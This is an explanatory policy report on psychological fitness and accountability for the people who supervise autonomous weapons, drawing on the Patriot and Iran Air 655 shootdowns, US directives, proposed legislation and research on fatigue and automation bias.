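# Fitness standards and accountability for human supervisors of autonomous weapon systems

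## What does a human supervisor of a weapon do, and what would fitness for it mean?

A human supervisor approves, monitors or can stop attacks by a weapon that does part of its own targeting. Air-defence missile crews have done this for decades. More people now have this role because of armed drones that find their own targets and software that proposes targets for a person to approve. A fitness standard would set psychological and medical conditions for holding such a post. Accountability concerns who has to explain a wrong decision and who bears the consequences.

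### Three kinds of weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Many writers therefore use the US military's categories, which come from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department sorts weapons mainly by what the operator does, and hardly at all by how sophisticated the machine is.

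A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The weapon can still find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank them, time the shot and steer the munition. A "fire and forget" homing missile is semi-autonomous because the operator picks an aircraft and launches the missile, and its seeker then guides it to that aircraft. The department also counts missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. Choosing a target for one of these missiles therefore partly involves judging what else might be in the area.

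A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, describes a hypothetical case at the boundary. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one and still count as following a human selection.

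Under the US Department of Defense's definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after somebody activates it, it can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used the words "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version dropped "human", but the new version also defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a drone that circles an area and dives on what it finds), has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence has said that a Russian loitering munition, the V2U, uses AI to choose its targets.

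Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. They can select and engage targets on their own, but they are designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The US Army's Patriot air-defence system works this way in its automatic mode. A stop button meets this definition only if somebody can press it in time, so the definition depends on the person as well as the machine.

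People often describe the same three arrangements by the operator's place in a decision loop. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the human is "in the loop" because the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen. With an operator-supervised weapon, the human is "on the loop", watching the weapon and able to halt it. With a fully autonomous weapon, the human is "out of the loop".

One machine can fit more than one of these categories. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out the whole mission on its own. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final call on each target. The operator is therefore in the loop because of policy, which could change. The definitions may also change, since the White House ordered the Pentagon in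 June 2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days.

### One engagement, from detection to launch

The Patriot is the best-documented example of what supervision involves. A battery has a radar, launchers, a power plant and a control station in a truck-mounted shelter. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) divides an engagement into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and a person has something to do at each step. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, led the Army's efforts to improve its operators' vigilance after the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft.

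The earliest judgements come before anything appears on the radar. Commanders and higher headquarters issue the rules of engagement, the air-defence plan and the orders that reserve parts of the sky for friendly aircraft, and the crew has to keep the battery's computer up to date with all of them. Somebody also has to choose the firing mode. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised leaving automatic mode off because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched automatic mode on against Iraqi Scuds. The Army continued this practice afterwards.

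Next the radar detects an object and the software classifies it, perhaps as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). Three people in the shelter read the result. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes their roles. The tactical control officer, typically a lieutenant or a warrant officer, runs the crew and usually decides whether to fire. The tactical control assistant is normally a sergeant, though the researchers saw more junior soldiers in the role, including a private in one unit. A communications operator handles reports and keeps the log.

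The crew can add context to the machine's classification. They can ask whether the track fits a known flight path, whether headquarters knows of a friendly aircraft there, and whether the object is behaving as its classification would suggest. If it looks hostile, they still have to ask whether the rules allow them to shoot at it. They may have as little as 30 seconds for this, according to a tactical control officer interviewed in White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, who added that the crew relies heavily on higher echelons to tell it what is a threat.

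The crew then approves or vetoes the engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the officer decides, and the assistant brings the launchers from standby to operating status and presses the switch marked "engage". In automatic mode, the crew decides whether to interfere. Someone higher in the chain of command may also hold authority. A tactical director at battalion level oversees several batteries, and as of 2017 the Air Force held the authority for any Patriot shot. After launch, the operator can still decide to abort the missile in flight.

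In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the Patriot's eleven engagements hit allied aircraft, and three aircrew died. After the first, which hit a British Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor, guided by its own seeker, hit a US Navy F-18. In effect, the commanders had moved the point of approval from the engage switch to the launcher order, and the tactical director did not realise it.

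The commander authorises the weapon's use, sets its limits and assigns the supervisor. A Patriot battery must have at least two certified crews, and three to operate around the clock in eight-hour shifts, so someone above the crew always decides who sits at the console and for how long.

The other supervisor is the analyst who approves targets that software has proposed. This person works earlier in the chain, often before anyone has aimed a weapon, and Just Security points to the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on that part of the work. Under the American definitions, a weapon remains semi-autonomous when software suggests and ranks targets, as long as an operator keeps control over the selection. The analyst selects a target by approving it. If the analyst approves out of habit, perhaps because of automation bias (the tendency to go along with a machine's recommendation),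 the machine has in effect chosen the target. The analyst also may not count as an operator, since the Department of Defense reserves that word for a person who operates a platform or weapon system, and it exempts systems that are not weapon systems from the directive.

### What "fit" can mean

Whether the tactical director in 2003 was fit for the post depends on why the order went wrong. Hawley leaves open whether the director did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or knew but forgot under pressure.

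Ignorance would be a failure of competence, the knowledge and skill that a person gains in training and can show in a test. Forgetting under pressure looks more like a matter of momentary state, meaning how tired, frightened, distracted or intoxicated a person is on a given shift. If a person tended to lose track of things under pressure on any shift, however much training they had, the problem would be one of lasting suitability, which covers stable traits and illness. Psychological screening exists to catch this sort of problem, but nothing in Hawley's account suggests that the director had it.

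Fitness in the strict sense covers lasting suitability and momentary state, but not competence. Competence is treated separately because more training will not treat a depressive illness, and a supervisor with a clean medical record may still not know what happens when a launcher goes to ready. Lasting suitability and momentary state also need to be checked at different times. Traits and most illnesses change over months or years, so a clinician can assess them before an appointment and at intervals after it. An annual examination will not detect the effects of a night without sleep, so somebody has to check the supervisor that day.

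Competence is the easiest of these qualities for armies to certify. Patriot crews take a series of increasingly advanced gunnery tests, and warrant officers must score at least 80 per cent on their basic course examinations. Before an overseas deployment, a team from outside the unit puts crews through three or four simulated air battles a day, in a process that can last two weeks. But Graves and colleagues, who watched two of these evaluations, found that they mostly exercised procedure. Situations that required a decision beyond the order of tasks came up only once or twice a day. When crews did badly, the evaluators tended to run the same scenario again, and the crews tended to repeat the steps they already knew. A crew could therefore earn its certificate without having shown much of the judgement a supervisor is there to provide, though no one can take the job without that certificate.

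### Control, judgement and the person who supplies them

Governments and campaigners have argued for years about how much a person must contribute to the use of an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense's directive requires designers to build a weapon so that the people who command and operate it can bring "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use. The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. In a 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government explained that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and functions of a single weapon. A person can exercise judgment without controlling the weapon manually, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it and then leaving it to run.

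"Meaningful human control" is the main alternative phrase, and it has no settled definition either. In its plain sense, it means that the person can make a difference because they know enough about the target and the weapon, have time to think, and have the power to change the outcome. Air defence shows why the word "meaningful" is needed. Hawley recalls that the Patriot has long operated under a requirement of "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined, and that officials would declare it met with little more than "a warm body" at the console. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, discusses the newer phrase alongside the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and the Patriot's friendly-fire cases.

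Both phrases presuppose a person who is able to judge. A designer can leave room for the operator's judgement but cannot ensure that the operator is capable of it. The department sensibly asks for displays that "trained operators" can readily understand, but a trained operator who is drunk, delusional or two days without sleep has the same screen and switches as anyone else. The weapon would pass its design review even though nobody would be exercising appropriate judgement over it, and it would be hard to call the control meaningful.

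For a weapon like the Harpy, the commander's judgement in advance may matter more than the operator's, since nobody at a console needs to choose the target once the weapon is flying by itself. We would then need to ask whether the commander is fit for the role. The argument is less convincing for supervised weapons, which are defined partly by the operator's ability to step in.

### Responsibility, liability and accountability

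After a wrong shot, "Who was responsible?" can mean three things. A person is morally responsible if they deserve blame, given what they knew and what they could control. They are legally liable if a court could convict them or order them to pay under a particular rule. They are accountable if they are required to explain the decision and bear legal, disciplinary or professional consequences for it.

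The F-18 case shows how these senses of responsibility differ. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch, which is disciplinary accountability. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do, which is an objection about moral blame. Neither view settles whether anyone broke the law. A government can also pay compensation for a death that was nobody's fault. Some philosophers and lawyers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine's action causes harm and no person meets the conditions for blame. Under the Department of Defense's ethical principles, its personnel will remain responsible for the use of AI, but the Department does not specify in which of these senses.

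We usually blame people less for mistakes they make when exhausted or ill, and we start to ask who assigned them to the post. This raises two questions about everyone in the chain of command, from the commander who sets the limits to the lieutenant with 30 seconds to decide. Should psychological fitness be a condition of the post, as competence already is? And when a supervisor's judgement is wrong, is the supervisor accountable, or are the people who declared the supervisor ready?

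## What do present rules require of supervisors?

The US Army requires a certificate of competence from anyone taking a post in a Patriot crew. We can start looking for a similar rule about a supervisor's psychological condition in Directive 3000.09, which covers the design, testing and use of most American autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The White House ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so we examine the 2023 text.

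### What the American directive asks of people

The broadest obligation is a duty of care. The US Department of Defense requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so "with appropriate care", a term it does not define, and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The same duty applies to the commander who authorises the weapon and the lieutenant who operates it. The department repeats the duty for the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in each region.

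Most of the other demands on people concern training. The under secretary for personnel sets policy for training individuals, units and staffs. Each military service must certify that its operators "have been trained" in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics, so that they can exercise appropriate human judgement. The services must also review their training periodically to make sure operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

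In this certificate, a service states that it trained its operators and what it trained them for, but it does not have to certify that a particular officer finished the course able to exercise judgment. A service may test for that, as the Army tries to do with simulated air battles, but it could arguably satisfy the directive with a good syllabus and an attendance record. The department goes further for the people who test the weapons, directing its research office to develop "workforce certification processes" and talent management for them.

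Before the military fields certain autonomous weapons, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the training, doctrine and displays have been shown to let people exercise judgement, and that operators and commanders use the training. This extra check is stricter because it must satisfy officials outside the service.

But many supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need it, and neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks, as long as they are aimed at objects such as missiles and aircraft. A Patriot battery guarding an air base would seem to qualify. These weapons still go through ordinary procurement approvals, and the services still have to certify the operators' training. Even so, this procedure does not require a senior official from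 outside the service to check whether the crew of a typical air-defence weapon is prepared to supervise it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

### Would any clause catch an unfit supervisor?

The directive has no provisions on psychological fitness, on monitoring supervisors on duty, or on suspending or removing those who become unfit. A lawyer could still try to read such a duty into more general wording in a few places.

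The definition of "failure" is the best candidate for a fitness requirement. The department requires the services to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and it lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among their causes. If an exhausted operator let the weapon shoot down a friendly aircraft, that would count as a failure, so one could argue that the services must keep exhausted operators away from the console. However, the directive's methods for minimising failures are design, testing, cybersecurity and training. They do not include checking whether operators have slept.

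The duty of care might also help. A commander who knowingly put a drunk lieutenant in charge of a battery would struggle to show that he had used the weapon with appropriate care. But this argument works mainly after something has gone wrong, and mainly against a commander who knew about the problem, so it does not oblige anyone to check for problems.

A service could also set fitness standards through a weapon's safety rules, which operators have to follow. The department defines these rules as guidance for personnel on hazards that present a significant risk of mishap. If the Army wrote a minimum rest period or a ban on alcohol into a weapon's safety rules, the directive would make that requirement binding on the crew, but the directive leaves it to the Army whether to do so.

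The directive often uses the word "monitoring", but nearly always in reference to the machine. Officials must watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that would require new tests. One slightly broader clause requires a "monitoring regime" for weapons that go through the senior review, which must be able to detect changes in how people use the weapon if those changes could contribute to failures. This might cover a crew that had stopped checking the computer's classifications. But the clause sits among provisions on tampering and cybersecurity, and it is hard to read it as a duty to observe a supervisor's mental state. The department's ethical principles for AI similarly require an ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, but they contain no equivalent requirement for its operator.

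The gap may exist partly because the group that advises on these reviews has no member from the personnel office. Its members come from the offices for policy, procurement, research, testing, AI and law, and several come from the Joint Staff.

An American commander can still remove a sick or drunk soldier from a console under the armed forces' general medical and disciplinary rules. Those rules apply to soldiers in all sorts of jobs, and Directive 3000.09 adds nothing to them for people who supervise weapons.

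Even the Pentagon's monitoring of machines looks uneven. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's "responsible AI" tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Continuously observing supervisors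 as well would take many more people than the Pentagon has so far assigned to this kind of oversight.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September. The Pentagon may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine earlier in the year.

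The memorandum partly indicates what the new version should contain. It mainly promotes faster adoption of AI, and it criticises earlier administrations for imposing "undue bureaucracy". It calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four terms as properties of machines. "Reliability", for instance, means that a system performs as required without failing.

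The memorandum gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to create a curriculum that would teach relevant staff to use AI in line with official guidance and keep them up to date on its capabilities and limits. This training would modestly improve competence, and it could reach analysts as well as weapon operators. The memorandum mentions vetting people only in a passage on protecting American AI technology from theft and attack, where the government offers to help private companies vet personnel.

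The memorandum's "Accountability" section makes commanders and heads of agencies responsible "at every level of command". Under that section, officials must not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and they must respect the privacy and constitutional rights of Americans. The section does not address who answers for a supervisor's mistake, such as a mistaken strike on a foreign village. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires AI systems to operate in accordance with applicable law, but it does not specify who answers when one is involved in an unlawful attack.

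Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, hope the rewrite will change whom the directive covers. In *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs force, even when the munition is simple. They point out that such software can already assign targets and decide when to strike, and that the directive classifies weapons by the human's role.

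Their proposal would matter to the analyst who approves targets on a screen. The analyst may not count as an operator now, so the services may have no duty under the directive to certify the analyst's training. A wider definition could extend that duty to the analyst, at least for software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, though software that only makes suggestions might still not be covered. But Bondar and Mande want the military to experiment with autonomy sooner, not to set stricter conditions on people. This is partly because they think human operators will not be able to keep up with the amount of data or the pace of decisions.

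### From starting an attack to watching one

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is its official procedure for deciding what to strike. Officials approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, so outsiders depend on a Bloomberg account, which NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting says that a human now "initiates actions", but that in future systems "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The human would then move from in the loop to on the loop, and in some cases out of it.

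This chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. But if it is right, more supervisors will spend their shifts watching for a machine's mistakes instead of choosing targets themselves. One would expect the military to say what it needs from people in that job. The doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix cautions that automation cannot replace human thinking. The doctrine also says that AI-assisted decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but NDTV reports that it does not supply them. Warnings like these call for care but do not explain how a commander can check whether an analyst is being careful.

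The doctrine is clearer about who is responsible. Commanders are responsible for the priorities, timing and effects of strikes in their area, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on "the human operator and the chain of command". Both the doctrine and the statement rule out blaming the software, but neither sets out how to divide responsibility between a commander who set a fast tempo and an operator who could not keep up with it.

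The same official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive's text does not require this, since it sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may well keep a human in the loop in practice, but it could change that practice without amending the directive.

### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed turning much of this policy into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the committee also tried to clarify the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive leaves vague.

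Under the draft, a human operator must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and end an engagement, and fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control. The weapon must give its controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Another provision would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would essentially ban applying lethal force with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgement. But Liang notes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

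The targeting records could improve accountability the most. In a case like the F-18 shootdown of 2003, a record of the machine's data and logic could show investigators what the machine had detected and why it proposed a target, though it would not settle what the tactical director knew or forgot. That would make it easier to distinguish a supervisor who ignored good information from one who never had it.

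The committee also wants a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than disasters and could show which crews, shifts or displays produce trouble. The categories Liang lists all concern the system's behaviour, though, and entries that describe only what the machine did would not show whether tired crews had more near misses than rested ones.

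A separate section, proposed by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study how the use of AI affects "essential warfighter skills". This part of the bill is the most directly concerned with the person. It recognizes that competence can fade after certification, which the directive hardly addresses beyond calling for periodic reviews of training. But the section would only require a study of skills, which would not have to cover illness, fatigue or temperament.

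The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave the details to the department. This difference matters more than usual because the directive is being rewritten. The Senate text would write the existing review process into law so that a new edition of the directive could not drop it, while the House text would leave the Pentagon freer to do so.

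The two chambers had not agreed on a final bill by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain and politically complicated, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the final bill omits the autonomy provisions, they may well return. The Senate text largely follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee in January 2027, after the Democrats' midterm victory.

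### A new command and new careers

A reorganisation may offer the best opportunity to set conditions for individual supervisors. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Under an internal memo of 30 November, the project's staff had until 4 December to direct the services on "career fields and ratings for robotics". Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

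A military career field normally has entry requirements, such as aptitude scores, medical standards and courses. If the services make robotics a career field, they will have to decide who may enter it, and they could include psychological screening or grounds for removal without waiting for a new directive. Setting such standards at the start would also be easier than imposing them later on thousands of people who already hold the posts.

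The memo gives little reason to expect this. It assigns the command to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and a force in a hurry to recruit operators has an incentive to keep its entry requirements low. A robotics career would also leave out some of the relevant people, such as air-defence officers and intelligence analysts, who may supervise a weapon or approve its targets without belonging to a robotics trade.

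The command's legal basis is also unsettled. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, and the Senate bill would provide for one for robotic and autonomous systems, responsible for joint training and doctrine. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate authority he already has, according to the memo.

### Britain, Australia and NATO

America's allies use similar language. The British Ministry of Defence's rules on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, call for "appropriate human oversight", according to an essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website. The ministry's wider policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate" human involvement. Britain therefore uses both rival phrases, and "context-appropriate" serves much the same purpose as "appropriate" in the American directive.

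NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgement and care and state that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Australia has taken a permissive position in the international talks. The Cove describes that position as aligned with AUKUS, Australia's security partnership with Britain and the United States.

These formulas differ in how much control they seem to guarantee, which campaigners have good reason to care about, but none of them sets a condition on the supervisor's health or state of mind.

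### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal force. The instrument could become a binding protocol or something weaker.

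Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the conference's result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument straight away.

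Many governments want firmer rules. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. In September 2025, 42 states had issued a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control", which Australia did not join. A state can support negotiations without having decided that the result should be binding, so 163 probably overstates the support for a strict treaty. The conference's failure to agree on a binding mandate also shows resistance.

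A binding protocol would change supervisors' position only if it contained duties concerning them. The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The bans would spare supervisors some impossible tasks, such as overseeing a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. Restrictions on the remaining weapons could include conditions for their supervisors. The experts still have to develop the instrument, so any state that wants such conditions has two years to propose them.

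## Why do supervisors misjudge?

Current rules hardly mention a supervisor's psychological condition. That omission matters only if unfit supervisors cause a fair share of the mistakes, because a fitness standard would prevent few mistakes that come from poor displays, loose rules or bad training. So for each cause of error we can ask whether a clinician, or an officer checking the crew at the start of a shift, could have noticed it beforehand.

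### Long watches and lost sleep

A supervisor may watch a weapon do nothing wrong for hours, then have a minute or less to stop it. Staying alert through those hours, known as vigilance, is tiring even though the supervisor seems to be doing very little. Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* collects much of the research on how soldiers perform when they are tired or frightened. In one study he cites, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. The effect was about twice as large in a follow-up that used a task in which soldiers had to keep holding back a response. Nearly all the soldiers in the follow-up were very good shots.

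These were shooting tests, so they are better evidence of how mental fatigue affects decisions than of how fast attention fades at a quiet console. Still, a Patriot shift lasts eight hours when a battery has three crews, much longer than 49 minutes. A check at the start of the shift would not detect this fatigue, because the shift itself causes it, so shorter shifts would help more.

Lost sleep is easier to detect in advance. According to research that Heller cites, performance on a task involving decisions and short-term memory fell by about 25 per cent for each day without sleep. In a Norwegian study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived military cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Another team put experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather and verbal abuse.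 The soldiers' and sailors' vigilance, reaction time, reasoning and memory all suffered, and the researchers judged the damage worse than that from drunkenness or sedatives.

Rangers and SEALs have passed some of the toughest selection in the American military, and it did not protect them from exhaustion, so stricter screening for lasting suitability would probably not solve the problem. An officer who asked each supervisor how long they had slept, and had the authority to send them to bed, might do better.

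### Trusting the machine

Complacency, which means checking a machine less because it has usually been right, can lead to automation bias. The resulting errors include omissions, where the person misses something because the machine gave no alert, and commissions, where the person acts on the machine's bad advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied errors of commission in a military setting. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds per picture. In most of these rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The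 recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

Participants who knew least about AI had about a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after receiving the algorithm's advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice picture wrong switched to follow the algorithm more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Because the advice was often correct, these figures are a better measure of willingness to defer to the algorithm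 than of bias.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger, using only the easier trials, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. When the researchers counted only trials in which the algorithm was wrong, and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

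The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice, which is encouraging for the Army, but it is hard to tell why. The public got only 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 per cent. Someone who is mostly guessing has little reason to resist advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they do not claim to have shown that West Point's training caused it. The public took the survey three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered. The survey also took only 12 minutes, so it did not test how cadets would respond to advice during a night shift.

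Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 per cent of trials. I would not put much weight on this figure. The algorithm was right in only about half the trials, so the figure would mean that people turned down roughly nine in ten of its correct recommendations. Many people had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

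A fitness test seems unlikely to catch automation bias. In the researchers' statistical model, none of trust in AI, age, sex or background in AI helped predict who would follow wrong advice, so the same questionnaire about AI would have been little use in screening applicants. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, a more accurate weapon could make even a healthy supervisor less careful.

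### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and a review of them by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

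The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Captain Will Rogers was directing the battle with one gun out of action, and the ship heeled during a full turn at 30 knots. American forces had been warned of a possible attack around the 4 July weekend. The aircraft was heading straight for the ship and did not answer the ship's radio calls. Rogers had less than five minutes after learning of the aircraft to decide whether to fire.

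His crew first labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". Then one of them picked up an identification code used by Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the contact was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The crew member had pointed the identification equipment at the airfield, and the equipment did not follow a moving aircraft unless somebody adjusted it by hand, so it may have picked up a different plane. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

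In the last minute, when the aircraft was between 12 and 15 miles away, the sailor who passed on tracking information began to report that it was descending, as an attacker might. It was actually climbing, and it was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Rogers gave the order 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

Crowe found in his review that the ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data, but he pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew were supposed to work that out from the data, and they misread or misreported some of it. His review therefore does not support Kahn and colleagues' account of this case, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer.

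The obvious explanation is stress, which tends to make people fix on part of a scene, hold less in working memory and stick rigidly to a course of action. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus*, the New York Times wrote before the report came out that investigators blamed the strain of being in combat for the first time. Heller cites a study that attributes the mistake to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A crew that expected an attack would have found it easy to believe that the aircraft was diving.

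Screening may not have excluded the sailor who misreported the altitude, since nothing in Crowe's review suggests that he had shown any sign of being unfit before that morning. Three other people on watch also believed the aircraft was descending, though Crowe was not sure that each had reached that view independently. Replacing the sailor might have prevented the error if the other three simply believed him, but not if all four misread the data, because then the expectation of an attack had affected much of the room.

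Crowe thought even accurate reports would probably not have changed Captain Rogers's decision. The aircraft would still have come from a military airfield, flown towards the ship and ignored its warnings, and the rules of engagement did not require Rogers to wait for an attack before firing. If Crowe was right, the crew might have killed the same 290 people even if it had made no mistakes.

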